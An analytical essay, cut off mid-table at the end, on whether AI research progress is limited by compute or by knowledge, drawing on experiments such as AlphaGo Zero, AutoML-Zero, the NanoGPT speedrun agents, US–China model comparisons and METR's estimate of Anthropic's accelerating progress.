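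Among innovations that took more than negligible computation, the compute used for the reported experiments has grown about 2.5-fold a year. If this continued, the median would reach 10^24 FLOP in 2028. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The experiments behind a typical published innovation have therefore been shrinking by about half each year relative to a frontier run. This is evidence against the assumption that useful experiments must use a fixed fraction of frontier training compute, at least for research that companies and universities publish.

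### Cheap to discover, expensive to use

The catalogue and the scaling experiments seem to disagree about how much compute matters because they measure different things. Barnett estimated how much compute it took to develop an innovation, while Gundlach and colleagues estimated how much compute the innovation saved at different scales. The transformer took little compute to develop and saves a very large amount in a large training run. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that it already reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 77 at the scale typical of 2017, so nobody needed an enormous run to notice the improvement.

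Barnett counts every innovation equally, but half of the innovations may account for more or less than half of the benefit. A cap at GPT-2's level would have allowed the transformer paper, which produced the largest gain that Gundlach and colleagues found. But if the cap also applied to training, nobody could have built the large models in which the transformer reduces the compute needed by a factor of hundreds. The two balancing rules perform about equally at 10^20 FLOP, so researchers confined to that scale would probably have missed Kaplan's mistake, though it would have made almost no difference to their models' performance.

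The studies conflict over whether discovery needs scale, and the catalogue has a serious bias on this question. It counts the experiments in published papers about ideas that worked, but leaves out failed ideas, preliminary trials and most of the later tests that showed a method still worked in large models. It also omits the compute Meta and DeepSeek spent choosing these innovations from thousands of published ones, and the secret methods of closed laboratories, which often work at the largest scales.

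Other omissions bias the result in the opposite direction. Barnett points out that most of these researchers had no strong reason to save compute. If their compute had been capped, they could have used smaller models, stopped unpromising runs earlier, or let their hardware run for longer. So although they used at least as much compute as they reported, the discovery may have required less.

The size of the correction matters more to a small laboratory than to a large one. Suppose an innovation of 2028 takes 10^24 FLOP, and there are 200 trials of that size for each success. The total is 2 × 10^26 FLOP. Running at full speed, a thousand H100s would need more than six years to do this, but a million would need less than two and a half days. A laboratory with a million chips could therefore search for innovations of the kind Barnett catalogued even if 199 trials in 200 failed. Running 200 trials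 at the full size of a frontier run would be impractical, because at 5 × 10^26 FLOP each they would occupy the same chips for more than three years.

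## Experiments on AI systems given human knowledge, or denied it

The researchers behind the innovations in Barnett's catalogue had all read earlier papers. An experimenter could measure how much compute such knowledge saves by building the same AI system twice, once with human knowledge and once without, and comparing the compute each needs to reach the same level. DeepMind came close to doing this with the board game Go.

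### Go with and without human games

The first AlphaGo was trained on 30 million moves by expert players, as the World Economic Forum (2017) reports, and then improved by playing against itself. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with only the rules and played random moves at first. As Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues explain in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, the program used its neural network in each position to guide a search through possible continuations. The search usually found better moves than the network alone, so DeepMind trained the network to predict the search's choices and the winner of each game, which made later searches stronger.

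*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) with a more general program, AlphaZero.

| Program | Used human games | Games against itself | Training time | Result in Go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Lee | yes | about 30 million | several months | Beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 |
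| AlphaGo Zero | no | 4.9 million | 3 days | Beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0 |
| AlphaGo Zero, larger network | no | 29 million | 40 days | Beat AlphaGo Master 89–11 |
| AlphaZero | no | 21 million | 34 hours | Beat the three-day AlphaGo Zero 60–40 |

AlphaGo Master had the same design as AlphaGo Zero but also used human games. For a more direct comparison, DeepMind trained a network of the same design on human games alone. That network played better at first, but AlphaGo Zero, which learned only by playing itself, overtook it within 24 hours of training, after about 1.6 million games.

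Training these systems in a few days took a lot of hardware. Smithsonian Magazine's *Latest AI Teaches Itself to Play Go With No Human Help* contrasts the four chips AlphaGo Zero needed to play a match with its predecessor's 48, and quotes David Silver, the lead researcher, as saying that "algorithms matter much more" than computation. The four chips don't include the hardware used for training. In training, AlphaGo Zero took about 0.4 seconds per move. If a game lasts 200 moves, playing 4.9 million games one at a time would take more than 12 years, so to finish in three days it must have played about 1,500 at once. AlphaZero used 5,000 of Google's first-generation AI chips to generate its games. At their peak speed of about 92 trillion operations per second each, they could perform at most 6 × 10^22 operations in 34 hours. That is not far below Cannell's unadjusted figure of 10^23 for everything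 a brain does while a person grows up and learns a profession.

Yudkowsky took AlphaZero as evidence that AI could soon surpass human knowledge, writing that it "blew past all accumulated human knowledge about Go after a day or so". In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, Cannell replied that AlphaZero had practised far more than any person could. Someone who played ten games a day for 50 years would play about 180,000, less than a hundredth of AlphaZero's total. He also argued that Go is simple enough that a small program can predict exactly what follows from any move. A small, fast network is therefore enough to play it, and most of a brain's capacity would be wasted. Such a network's skill is also narrow. *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that an AlphaZero network trained on shogi cannot play Go well.

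Yudkowsky is right that centuries of recorded experience can be easy to replace. In Go, though, it was easy because a computer can play a whole game and learn the result with very little compute, while testing a new training method takes more.

AlphaGo Zero also did without human knowledge of Go, but it relied on knowledge of AI. DeepMind trained four networks on the same games to see how much their design mattered. Using residual connections, which came from research on image recognition, raised playing strength by over 600 rating points. Using one network instead of two for choosing moves and judging positions added about another 600. Each 600 points multiplies the odds of winning by about 32.

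### Searching for learning algorithms from scratch

In *AutoML-Zero*, Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) tried to remove knowledge of AI as well. Their system wrote programs with three parts, which set up the memory, made predictions and learned from the correct answers. It began with empty programs and could use 65 mathematical operations, all at about high-school level. In each cycle, it discarded the oldest program, picked the best of about ten random others, copied it and usually made a random change to the copy.

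Useful programs are rare in such a search. Even for fitting a simple linear relationship, random search found only one acceptable program in 10 million. Evolutionary search was five times as efficient on that task, and its advantage grew as the problems got harder.

The main search ran on 10,000 processor cores, each testing 2,000 to 10,000 programs per second. Over the usual five days, the total was 9 to 43 trillion tests. The best program could tell two kinds of object apart in tiny images 84.1% of the time. A hand-designed two-layer neural network, tuned with the same total compute, was right 82.2% of the time. The evolved program contained several techniques that researchers already knew, such as averaging a network's weights during training.

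If each core performed 10 billion operations per second, the search took about 4 × 10^19 operations, which is also Barnett's figure for all the experiments reported in the transformer paper. With about the same compute, people who knew the literature produced the transformer, while the search, which started from nothing, produced something slightly better than a very simple network. The comparison is rough because the transformer's inventors also relied on decades of earlier experiments, but they could read about those experiments instead of repeating them.

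The search also relied on some human knowledge. In a separate experiment, it rediscovered backpropagation, the standard way to work out how each weight contributed to an error, but only after Real and colleagues had limited it to the operations that a two-layer network needs. They also note that in a related field, the automatic design of neural networks, comparable experiments went from using hundreds of GPUs to using one within two years. The experiments needed fewer GPUs because people made better choices about which designs to search.

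DeepMind has had more success by keeping most of what people know and searching for one missing piece. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* introduced a way to learn the rule by which a program improves through trial and error, including what the program should try to predict. In 2025, Oh, Kemaev and colleagues applied the idea on a larger scale. They ran hundreds of learning programs in different video games, all using the same neural network as their rule, and adjusted that network to make the programs learn better. The resulting rule matched or beat the best rules designed by people, even in games not used in the search, and it kept improving as they added games and experience.

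So a search that starts from human methods can beat them. The improvement still takes compute, and the search depends on games that produce a score automatically.

### Replicating published papers

Language models begin with far more human knowledge than any of these systems, because they are trained on much of the research literature. Researchers can test whether the models can use this knowledge by giving them a paper and asking them to reproduce its results.

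*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) gave AI agents 20 papers from a leading 2024 conference and required them to write the code from scratch and run the experiments. The team worked with the papers' authors to divide the work into 8,316 small requirements, arranged in a tree for each paper with a weight on every branch. A language model marked each requirement as passed or failed, and the weighted marks were combined into a score for the paper. For example, if half the marks for a paper were for code and half for results, an agent that wrote perfect code but never got it to run would score 50%.

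The best agent in the original test used a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and scored 21.0%. Researchers with machine learning PhDs did better on the papers they attempted. Those scores are now out of date because agents have become much better at this kind of engineering.

A full test takes a lot of time and compute, so a lighter version checks the code without running it. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) used the lighter version and stopped the agents after an hour, because earlier tests had shown little improvement after that. Newer agents tend to stop early. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026), when an agent pauses, the software tells it to continue and that it has plenty of time left. An agent that stops early leaves compute unused, so extra chips would not help it.

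Replication tests measure whether an agent can turn a description into a working experiment, but not how much the description helped, because no agent has to reach the same result without the paper.

### Hints in the language-model speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun allows that comparison because contestants all use eight H100s, and each record comes with its code and an explanation. Between June 2024 and May 2025, they cut the training time from 45 minutes to under three. Some of their methods also work in larger models. The best known is Muon, a method for adjusting a network's weights, which the developers of Kimi K2, a large Chinese model, later used.

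Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, turned the records into 19 tasks. An agent receives the code for one record and tries to match the next. Its score is the share of the speed-up it recovers:

share recovered = (old record − agent's time) / (old record − new record)

If the record fell from ten minutes to eight and the agent reaches nine, it has recovered half of the improvement. Some agents got no hint, while others got pseudocode (an outline of the new program), a description in ordinary language, a short imitation of a research paper, or a combination of these. The table gives the best results across the five search methods the team tried for o3-mini, the strongest model overall.

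| Hint | Share of the speed-up recovered |
|---|---|
| None | under 20% |
| Description | 26% |
| Short paper | 25% |
| Pseudocode | 43% |
| All three | 46% |

Good hints more than doubled what the agent achieved with the same number of attempts. The most useful single hint was closest to code, which fits the earlier point that researchers leave much of what they know out of their papers.

More information did not always help. DeepSeek-R1 generally did worse with a single hint than with none, apparently because it tried complicated changes and introduced bugs. One record relied on a software tool that the models may not have seen in training. When Zhao and colleagues added instructions for the tool, o3-mini recovered only 6% of that speed-up, down from 10% without them. They also asked o3-mini to reproduce several records in a row, building on its own code each time. It recovered about 60%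 of the first speed-up, 20% of the second and none of the third.

These results are from 2025, and the models may already have seen some of the records in training, so even the agents without hints may have had some of the knowledge. The number of attempts was also fixed. Measuring how much compute a hint saves would require letting the agents without hints continue until they caught up.

### Agents that set new records

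By April 2026, AI agents had been credited with four recent speedrun records, according to METR (2026). *Aster* (2026) describes one of them. The AI system Aster cut the time from 96.8 to 95.2 seconds in eight rounds of changes, mainly by moving data more efficiently inside the chips and avoiding repeated calculations. METR roughly estimates that each 1% reduction in time takes $2,500 of human labour, which makes that gain worth about $4,000.

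Prime Intellect, a company that trains AI models, ran a larger experiment, described in *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026). Two agents worked for two weeks on a version of the contest in which the goal is to use as few training steps as possible. They did about 10,000 runs and cut the number of steps from 2,990, the best human result, to 2,930, a gain of 2%. The runs took about 14,000 hours on H200s, chips with about the same peak speed as H100s. That is at most 5 × 10^22 FLOP, over a thousand times Barnett's figure for the transformer paper. Unlike Barnett's figure, this one includes failed trials, but the agents clearly relied on a great deal of trial and error.

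Later results suggest that better models need fewer trials. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* covers 153 runs by 18 models, each with eight H200s. The best results appear in Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*:

| Model | Steps needed, after 24 hours of work | Best result | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 |
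| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 3.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 6.1 |

Fable 5 got further in one day than Opus 4.8 did in three or GPT-5.6 Sol did in six, on the same hardware. Its whole run used at most 1,700 H200-hours, about an eighth of what the two agents had used in May, and produced a much better final result. This is some of the most direct evidence that a better researcher can make up for fewer experiments.

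This evidence is not conclusive, because the table shows only each model's best result, the models worked with different software, and newer ones may have read about earlier records. If they had, part of the saving came from reading, which also supports the knowledge-centred view. Fable 5 still benefited from more compute. The published percentages imply a starting point of 3,290 steps, so it made half its progress on the first day and needed more than a week for the other half.

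Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve searches in a similar way. A language model proposes changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the system builds on the best ones. DeepMind reported in 2025 that AlphaEvolve had made one of the calculations used to train its Gemini models 23% faster. Gemini models also propose AlphaEvolve's changes, so an AI had improved its own training code. Total training time fell by only 1%, which implies that the calculation had taken up about a twentieth of that time.

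*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists several similar systems. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, coding agents modify their own code, and the system uses scores on programming tests to decide which versions to keep. This resembles Yudkowsky's self-rewriting AI, except that some parts of the search process stay fixed. METR warns that such achievements are hard to compare with human effort and that developers are more likely to report successes than failures.

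### Choosing experiments without running them

An AI that could predict which ideas would work could skip most experiments. Suppose one idea in 200 works, an AI is equally accurate at judging good and bad ideas, and a laboratory tests only the ideas the AI approves.

| Accuracy | Trials per success | Good ideas lost |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 200 | 50% |
| 60% | 134 | 40% |
| 77% | 60 | 23% |
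| 90% | 23 | 10% |
| 99% | 3 | 1% |

Moderate accuracy would save a lot of compute, but a tenfold saving requires an accuracy of about 91%.

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen and colleagues (2025) gave models two ideas from published research and asked which had performed better. A version of GPT-4.1 that they had trained on 6,000 earlier comparisons, and that could search the literature, was right 77% of the time. On unpublished ideas, it was right about 64% of the time. Ordinary models did no better than guessing, even when they could search the same literature.

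So access to papers was not enough. The model improved after it was trained on thousands of recorded outcomes, which reused experiments other people had already run. An AI company has many more of these records, including records of its failures. But picking the better of two published ideas is easier than finding the one idea in 200 that works, and the lower score on unpublished ideas is probably a better indication of how the model would perform in new research.

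Coming up with the idea is also difficult. *Reconstruction* (2026) tests whether a model can work out a paper's central idea from the list of earlier works it cites. On recent papers, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.1 in machine learning and averaged 12.0 across six scientific fields. GPT-5.6 Sol Pro scored 7.2 and averaged 11.2. Both models scored lowest in machine learning. A low score does not show that a model's own ideas were bad, since the same earlier works can lead to more than one good paper.

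### Research with and without a cheap test

Agents do best where they can check their own work. In the Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher, a project Kirgis and colleagues list, several agents worked in parallel on better ways to train a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one. A program scored each method by how well the resulting model performed, so an agent could try a method, see the result and try again. The agents outperformed human experts on this task.

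Kirgis and colleagues tested whole research projects, where no program can score the result. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that had been submitted to a leading conference, so the agents could not look up the answers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, more credit for GPUs, and full access to the web. The researchers then had the papers' authors review the results, because peer review is unreliable. When the same conference had two committees review the same papers, it found that about half the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again.

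The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering without help. They also proposed directions much like those the authors had taken. But they tested their ideas on small or artificial data sets, treated weak negative results as real findings, and gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. Other AI systems pointed out many of the problems in dozens of reviews, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. The authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. A second attempt at one question, using GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same way.

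The agents lacked the judgement to see that an experiment had not answered the question and to design a better one. They do not seem to have lacked literature or compute, since they could read anything on the web and both spent less than half of their budget for running the model. The evidence comes from only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the submissions. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test with Fable 5 and other newer models.

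An agent that can easily test its ideas can make up for poor judgement by trying many of them, so its progress depends on compute as well as on what it has read. When testing is hard, extra compute helps little until the agent can recognise a good result. Part of the gap may come from training. Developers can most easily reward a model for success on tasks that a computer can score, so it gets the most practice on those. If that is the main cause, training on records of past research might narrow the gap, as it did for the model that learned to predict outcomes.

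Much research on frontier models falls between these cases, because the results are easy to measure but full training runs are so expensive that a company can afford only a few a year. If small trials predict the result at full size, agents can search for better methods as they do in the speedrun. Otherwise, someone has to decide which method to try in a large run, and none of these experiments shows an AI making that decision well.

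## Laboratories that have the knowledge but little compute

Since October 2022, US export controls have restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. Chinese companies can read the same papers as American ones and hire from the same field, but they have far fewer chips, so comparing the two groups provides a natural experiment. Chinese companies would catch up or take the lead if knowledge were enough, and would fall further behind if compute decided everything.

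*中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, cites an estimate that OpenAI and Anthropic will each control the equivalent of 1.8 million Nvidia B300 chips by the end of 2026. That is five times as much compute as ByteDance's AI research team and more than 36 times as much as DeepSeek.

If the leaders' compute has grown fourfold a year, they had a fifth of today's amount 14 months ago and a 36th about 31 months ago. A follower that had a 36th of the leaders' compute and knew only what they knew then would be about 31 months behind. Most estimates put the best Chinese models, including DeepSeek's, four to eight months behind. So what these companies have learned since then, from whatever source, has made up for much of their shortage of compute, but they have not caught up.

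### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

DeepSeek, which grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, made this experiment famous. In a December 2024 technical report, it said that training its V3 model took 2.788 million GPU-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia had modified to comply with the export rules. At an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour, the training cost $5.6 million. A month later DeepSeek released R1, a version of V3 that reasons at length before it answers. American companies were spending far more, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value in a day. DeepSeek later put the cost of R1's extra training at $294,000.

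DeepSeek stated in the report that the $5.6 million excluded earlier research and trial runs. The final run used 2,048 chips for about eight weeks, and renting them for a whole year would have cost $36 million. If final runs took a tenth of DeepSeek's research compute, as Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI in 2024, the total would have been $56 million, excluding salaries. The $5.6 million figure is therefore useful for comparing training runs, but it doesn't show the cost of developing the ability to do such a run.

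Epoch AI has estimated the training compute of several later models and rated them on its Capabilities Index.

| Model | Developer | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 147 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146 |
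| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 |

Kimi K2.5, released by the Beijing company Moonshot less than six months after GPT-5, scored within two points of it with about an eleventh of the compute. Epoch AI marks its figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 as speculative, but the difference in compute is probably too large to be an error. It is also too large to be ordinary algorithmic progress, since even methods that improve tenfold a year would improve only about threefold in that time. Either Moonshot had much better methods than OpenAI, or it had help not shown in the table, or the scores overstate its model's ability.

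### How many months behind

Researchers usually measure the lag by finding when the best American model first performed as well as the best Chinese one does now. Many compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones, because most of the best open-weight models are Chinese. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) makes this comparison for Epoch AI. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, and its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a model from Z.ai, a Beijing company. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers only hacking and related skills. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the blogger scaling01 (2026), estimates the lag of Moonshot's Kimi K3 on two indexes.

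| Models | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Best Chinese models since 2023 | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 | Epoch AI |
| Best open-weight models, January to May 2026 | 4 months, up from 3 in October 2025 | Edwards and Emberson |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | 8 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 6 months | CAISI |
| Open-weight models in 2026, cyber skills only | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 in most of 2025 | AISI |
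| Kimi K3, July 2026 | 1.5 or 5 months, depending on the index | scaling01 |

How far behind a model appears depends on which tests are used. V4 Pro looked about two months behind on the benchmarks that DeepSeek selected for its own report. CAISI included tests that developers could not have seen, and measured a lag of eight months. In three mathematics competitions, V4 Pro scored 96% or 97%, close to GPT-5.5's 96% to 100%. On PortBench, an unpublished test of rewriting software tools in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. *How far behind are open models?* found a similar pattern across 17 benchmarks, with a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones.

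Percentage gaps between models on public tests are hard to interpret. A developer may have tuned its model to the tests, or the questions may have leaked into its training data. Public tests also tend to be older and easier, and two models that both score near 100% look alike even if one is much stronger. Stanford HAI put the American lead at 2.7% in April (Caixin Global, 2026), and Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 9% in May and 6% in June (ChinaTechNews.com, *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, 2026). On CAISI's scale, however, GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task in the spring were more than ten times those of V4 Pro.

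For most of 2026 the gap seemed to be narrowing. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned newspaper China Daily, put it at about 3% in October, the lowest on record. Later that month the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced several tests in its index, so that 60% of the score came from private questions or answers. The change in tests alone increased the best closed model's lead over the best open-weight model from 3 points to 12.

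In the following six weeks, the best American score rose from 58 to 65 and the best Chinese score from 46 to 47, Huxiu reports. This widened the gap to 18 points, and the tests can't explain the change. But six weeks is a short time, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all released new models during it. A single release can change the lag considerably. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb writes that the lag of open-weight models peaked at almost ten months with DeepSeek V3. *How far behind are open models?* dates the smallest gap to the release of R1, one month later.

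All these comparisons use released models, so they miss any lead a company has in unreleased ones. Anthropic's staff were using Mythos Preview in February 2026, but the company first gave it to selected outsiders in April. Scaling01 therefore also projected from the April release that Chinese models would take another 9 to 11 months to match Mythos Preview, about twice the lag measured by looking back.

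### Learning from a stronger model's answers

Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, is one reason a follower can achieve so much with little compute. The follower can query the stronger model through the same paid service that ordinary customers use, and can also have the stronger model grade the weaker one's work.

If a model solves a certain kind of problem once in 1,000 attempts, collecting 10,000 worked solutions to train it on by trial and error takes ten million attempts. A stronger model that succeeds half the time can supply them in 20,000. DeepSeek compared the two methods in its paper on R1, using a Chinese model with 32 billion weights. After long training by trial and error, the model solved 47% of the problems from a 2024 mathematics contest. When it was trained on R1's answers instead, it solved 73%.

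Distillation helps followers more than leaders because a leader has no stronger model to learn from. A leader can at most distil its own largest model into a cheaper one, as scaling01 suspects Anthropic did to make Fable 5 from Mythos Preview. A follower that relies on distillation has to wait for the leader to release a model, then collect its answers and train on them, so it would stay a few months behind whether the leader moved quickly or slowly. The steady lag of Chinese models fits this pattern, but it is weak evidence of how fast they would improve with nobody ahead of them.

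Nobody outside these companies knows how much they rely on distillation. The US House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models, but it was also arguing for measures against Chinese AI. *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk* (Yu, 2026) reports allegations that Moonshot distilled American models for Kimi K3. The best evidence comes from attempts to stop distillation. Z.AI, the developer of GLM-5.2, planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November 2026. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said the model was late partly because American safeguards against distillation had become more effective.

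Kimi K3's uneven abilities may be another sign of distillation. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it did far worse than the newest American models at tasks such as turning a software flaw into a working attack. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may be the reason. American companies block many requests for help with such tasks, so there would be fewer answers to copy.

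Copying can't explain all of the Chinese laboratories' results, though. Kimi K3.1 Pro had the highest score of any model on the command-line test, one of nine in Artificial Analysis's October index. Chinese laboratories also make their own discoveries. OpenAI showed in September 2024 that training a model to reason at length worked, but did not publish the method. DeepSeek had a working version four months later and published it. Knowing that an approach works can still save a laboratory many failed trials.

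### When the rented chips go

Chinese companies have also used Nvidia chips without importing them, by renting time in data centres abroad. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence to supply these companies with large amounts of computing power from such chips. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reports that Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months and expects the gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute.

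What this implies about the need for compute depends on how much of Moonshot's compute is overseas, which is not public. If half is overseas, the company would work for twice as long with half the chips, so each release would take as much computing as before and nothing could replace the lost compute. If nine tenths is overseas, each release would take only a fifth as much computing, so Moonshot would be making up for most of the loss with better methods or smaller models. In both cases, the company expects to slow down with fewer chips, even though it would keep its staff and their knowledge.

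This forecast comes from a company that wants the rule relaxed and so has reason to emphasise the harm. The delay could also come mostly from the final training run, which takes longer on fewer chips however good the research is. The amount by which Moonshot's next models improve would be more informative.

Z.AI has already had to work with limited compute. GLM-5.5 was to have about 3 trillion weights, but the new rule could delay it until 2027. Meanwhile, the company released GLM-5.4, which is built on an existing model with 750 billion weights. The company says its new design lets it match models three or four times larger. GLM-5.4 scored 10 points more than its predecessor on the Artificial Analysis index, a large gain for a model of the same size. But Huxiu reports that GLM-5.4 costs $5.08 per task and scores 42, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol costs $1.01 and scores 57. Prices are only a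 rough guide to compute, but some of GLM-5.4's gain may have come from using more compute to answer each question.

### Uncounted chips, secrets and people

Chinese companies may have more compute than outsiders know about. Besides renting chips abroad, some may have obtained banned ones, and the allegations against Moonshot include the use of export-controlled Nvidia hardware. If so, the shortage is smaller than it looks, and knowledge has made up for less missing compute. Distillation, tuning to benchmarks and unreleased American models all make a laboratory with few chips look closer to inventing frontier methods than it is.

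The leading companies keep their best methods and their staff's tacit knowledge to themselves. A Chinese laboratory that trails by six months may be missing some of that knowledge as well as the chips, so attributing the whole lag to compute could overstate the effect of compute. Differences in talent are harder to judge. China has tens of thousands of AI researchers, but a frontier model may depend on a few hundred people, and nobody has compared those small groups across laboratories well enough to adjust the lag for talent.

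Companies with plenty of chips but weaker results are a useful comparison. Grok 4 scored lower than GPT-5 despite using far more compute. Google owns more AI chips than almost anyone, yet in July 2026 scaling01 found that Google's models were behind the best Chinese ones on the Artificial Analysis index. In October, Google's best model was still 8 points behind Anthropic's. Its position has since improved, and by 8 December Google, OpenAI and Anthropic held all of the top ten places.

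## What has been observed inside the leading laboratories

In the second half of 2026, METR had access to Anthropic's records that let it see how fast the company's unreleased models were improving and how much compute was used to train them. People who compare released models have to guess at this information.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October, METR had about 2.5 full-time-equivalent staff at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the staff interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal figures on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. They did not try out the unreleased models.

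Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they called this estimate highly uncertain.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index, analysed in other ways | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
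| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgement, including unpublished evidence | about 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised the team |

METR dated each unreleased model by the day most employees could use it, which put it on the same timeline as the released models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the results for the released models alone could be explained by a single jump when Mythos appeared, with the old pace before and after it. The newer unreleased models make that explanation much less plausible.

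The range from 1.1 to 2.9 arises largely because the index's users have to assume how task difficulty is distributed in order to combine many tests into one scale. If the assumption stretches the upper end of the scale, recent gains look larger. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR found most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well, so the scores alone give little reason to prefer one to another.

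METR suggested two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may be too low, which would exaggerate the later growth, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. Anthropic had also made relatively slow progress before late 2025, so almost any later period would look fast by comparison.

Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that most persuaded METR, so readers cannot check it. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic told METR that it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is some evidence for the knowledge-centred view, since such information would be of little use to rivals if progress depended only on chips.

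Two other facts give the estimate some support. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research but had not yet doubled its pace. According to Brinsa, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of that report. The finding was also not what informed observers had expected. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who models AI progress, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

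### Ruling out faster growth in training compute

Anthropic's training compute was already growing before October 2025, so it could explain a faster pace of progress after that only if it had started growing faster.

Suppose, in round figures, that training compute had been growing fourfold a year and algorithms had been improving threefold, so that effective compute grew 12-fold a year. Two years at that rate would increase effective compute 144-fold. To achieve that in one year while algorithms still improved threefold, a company would need to increase its training compute 48-fold. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that Anthropic's total spending on compute has been growing about fourfold a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. A company can put more of its chips into training, but a 48-fold increase would be obvious in its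 records.

METR, which had records that outsiders lacked, is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration in AI progress, as Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Outsiders had been unable to settle this. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Mythos Preview, could only offer a guess of about 10^27 FLOP for the model's training compute. That would be roughly on the industry's long-term trend, but it could still have been a jump for Anthropic, in which case the faster progress might have been temporary.

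METR is less certain about what did cause the acceleration. The team guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it by October 2026, and that other factors had played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by itself, though researchers described "signs of life" that might soon lead to such contributions. The 80% therefore refers mostly to AI that helps people do research.

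### Tadepalli's reply: the compute used for experiments

According to Brinsa, another researcher told METR that coding one idea could once take a day or two, so some experiments never happened. With AI writing the code, people try far more ideas. But running more experiments takes more chips, and METR's statement about training compute doesn't cover the compute used for experiments.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that Anthropic probably increased its experimental compute as AI sped up its researchers, and that this deserves much of the credit. The argument uses a model by Greenblatt:

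speed of software progress = constant × L^0.55 × C^0.45

This is the Cobb–Douglas form again, where L is human and AI research labour, C is experimental compute, and the labour share is 0.55. If software progress has become twice as fast, the formula allows more than one explanation.

| | Research labour | Experimental compute, compared with its old trend | Speed of software progress |
|---|---|---|---|
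| AI alone | 3.5 times | unchanged | 3.5^0.55 ≈ 2 times |
| AI and more compute | 2 times | 2 times | 2^0.55 × 2^0.45 = 2 times |

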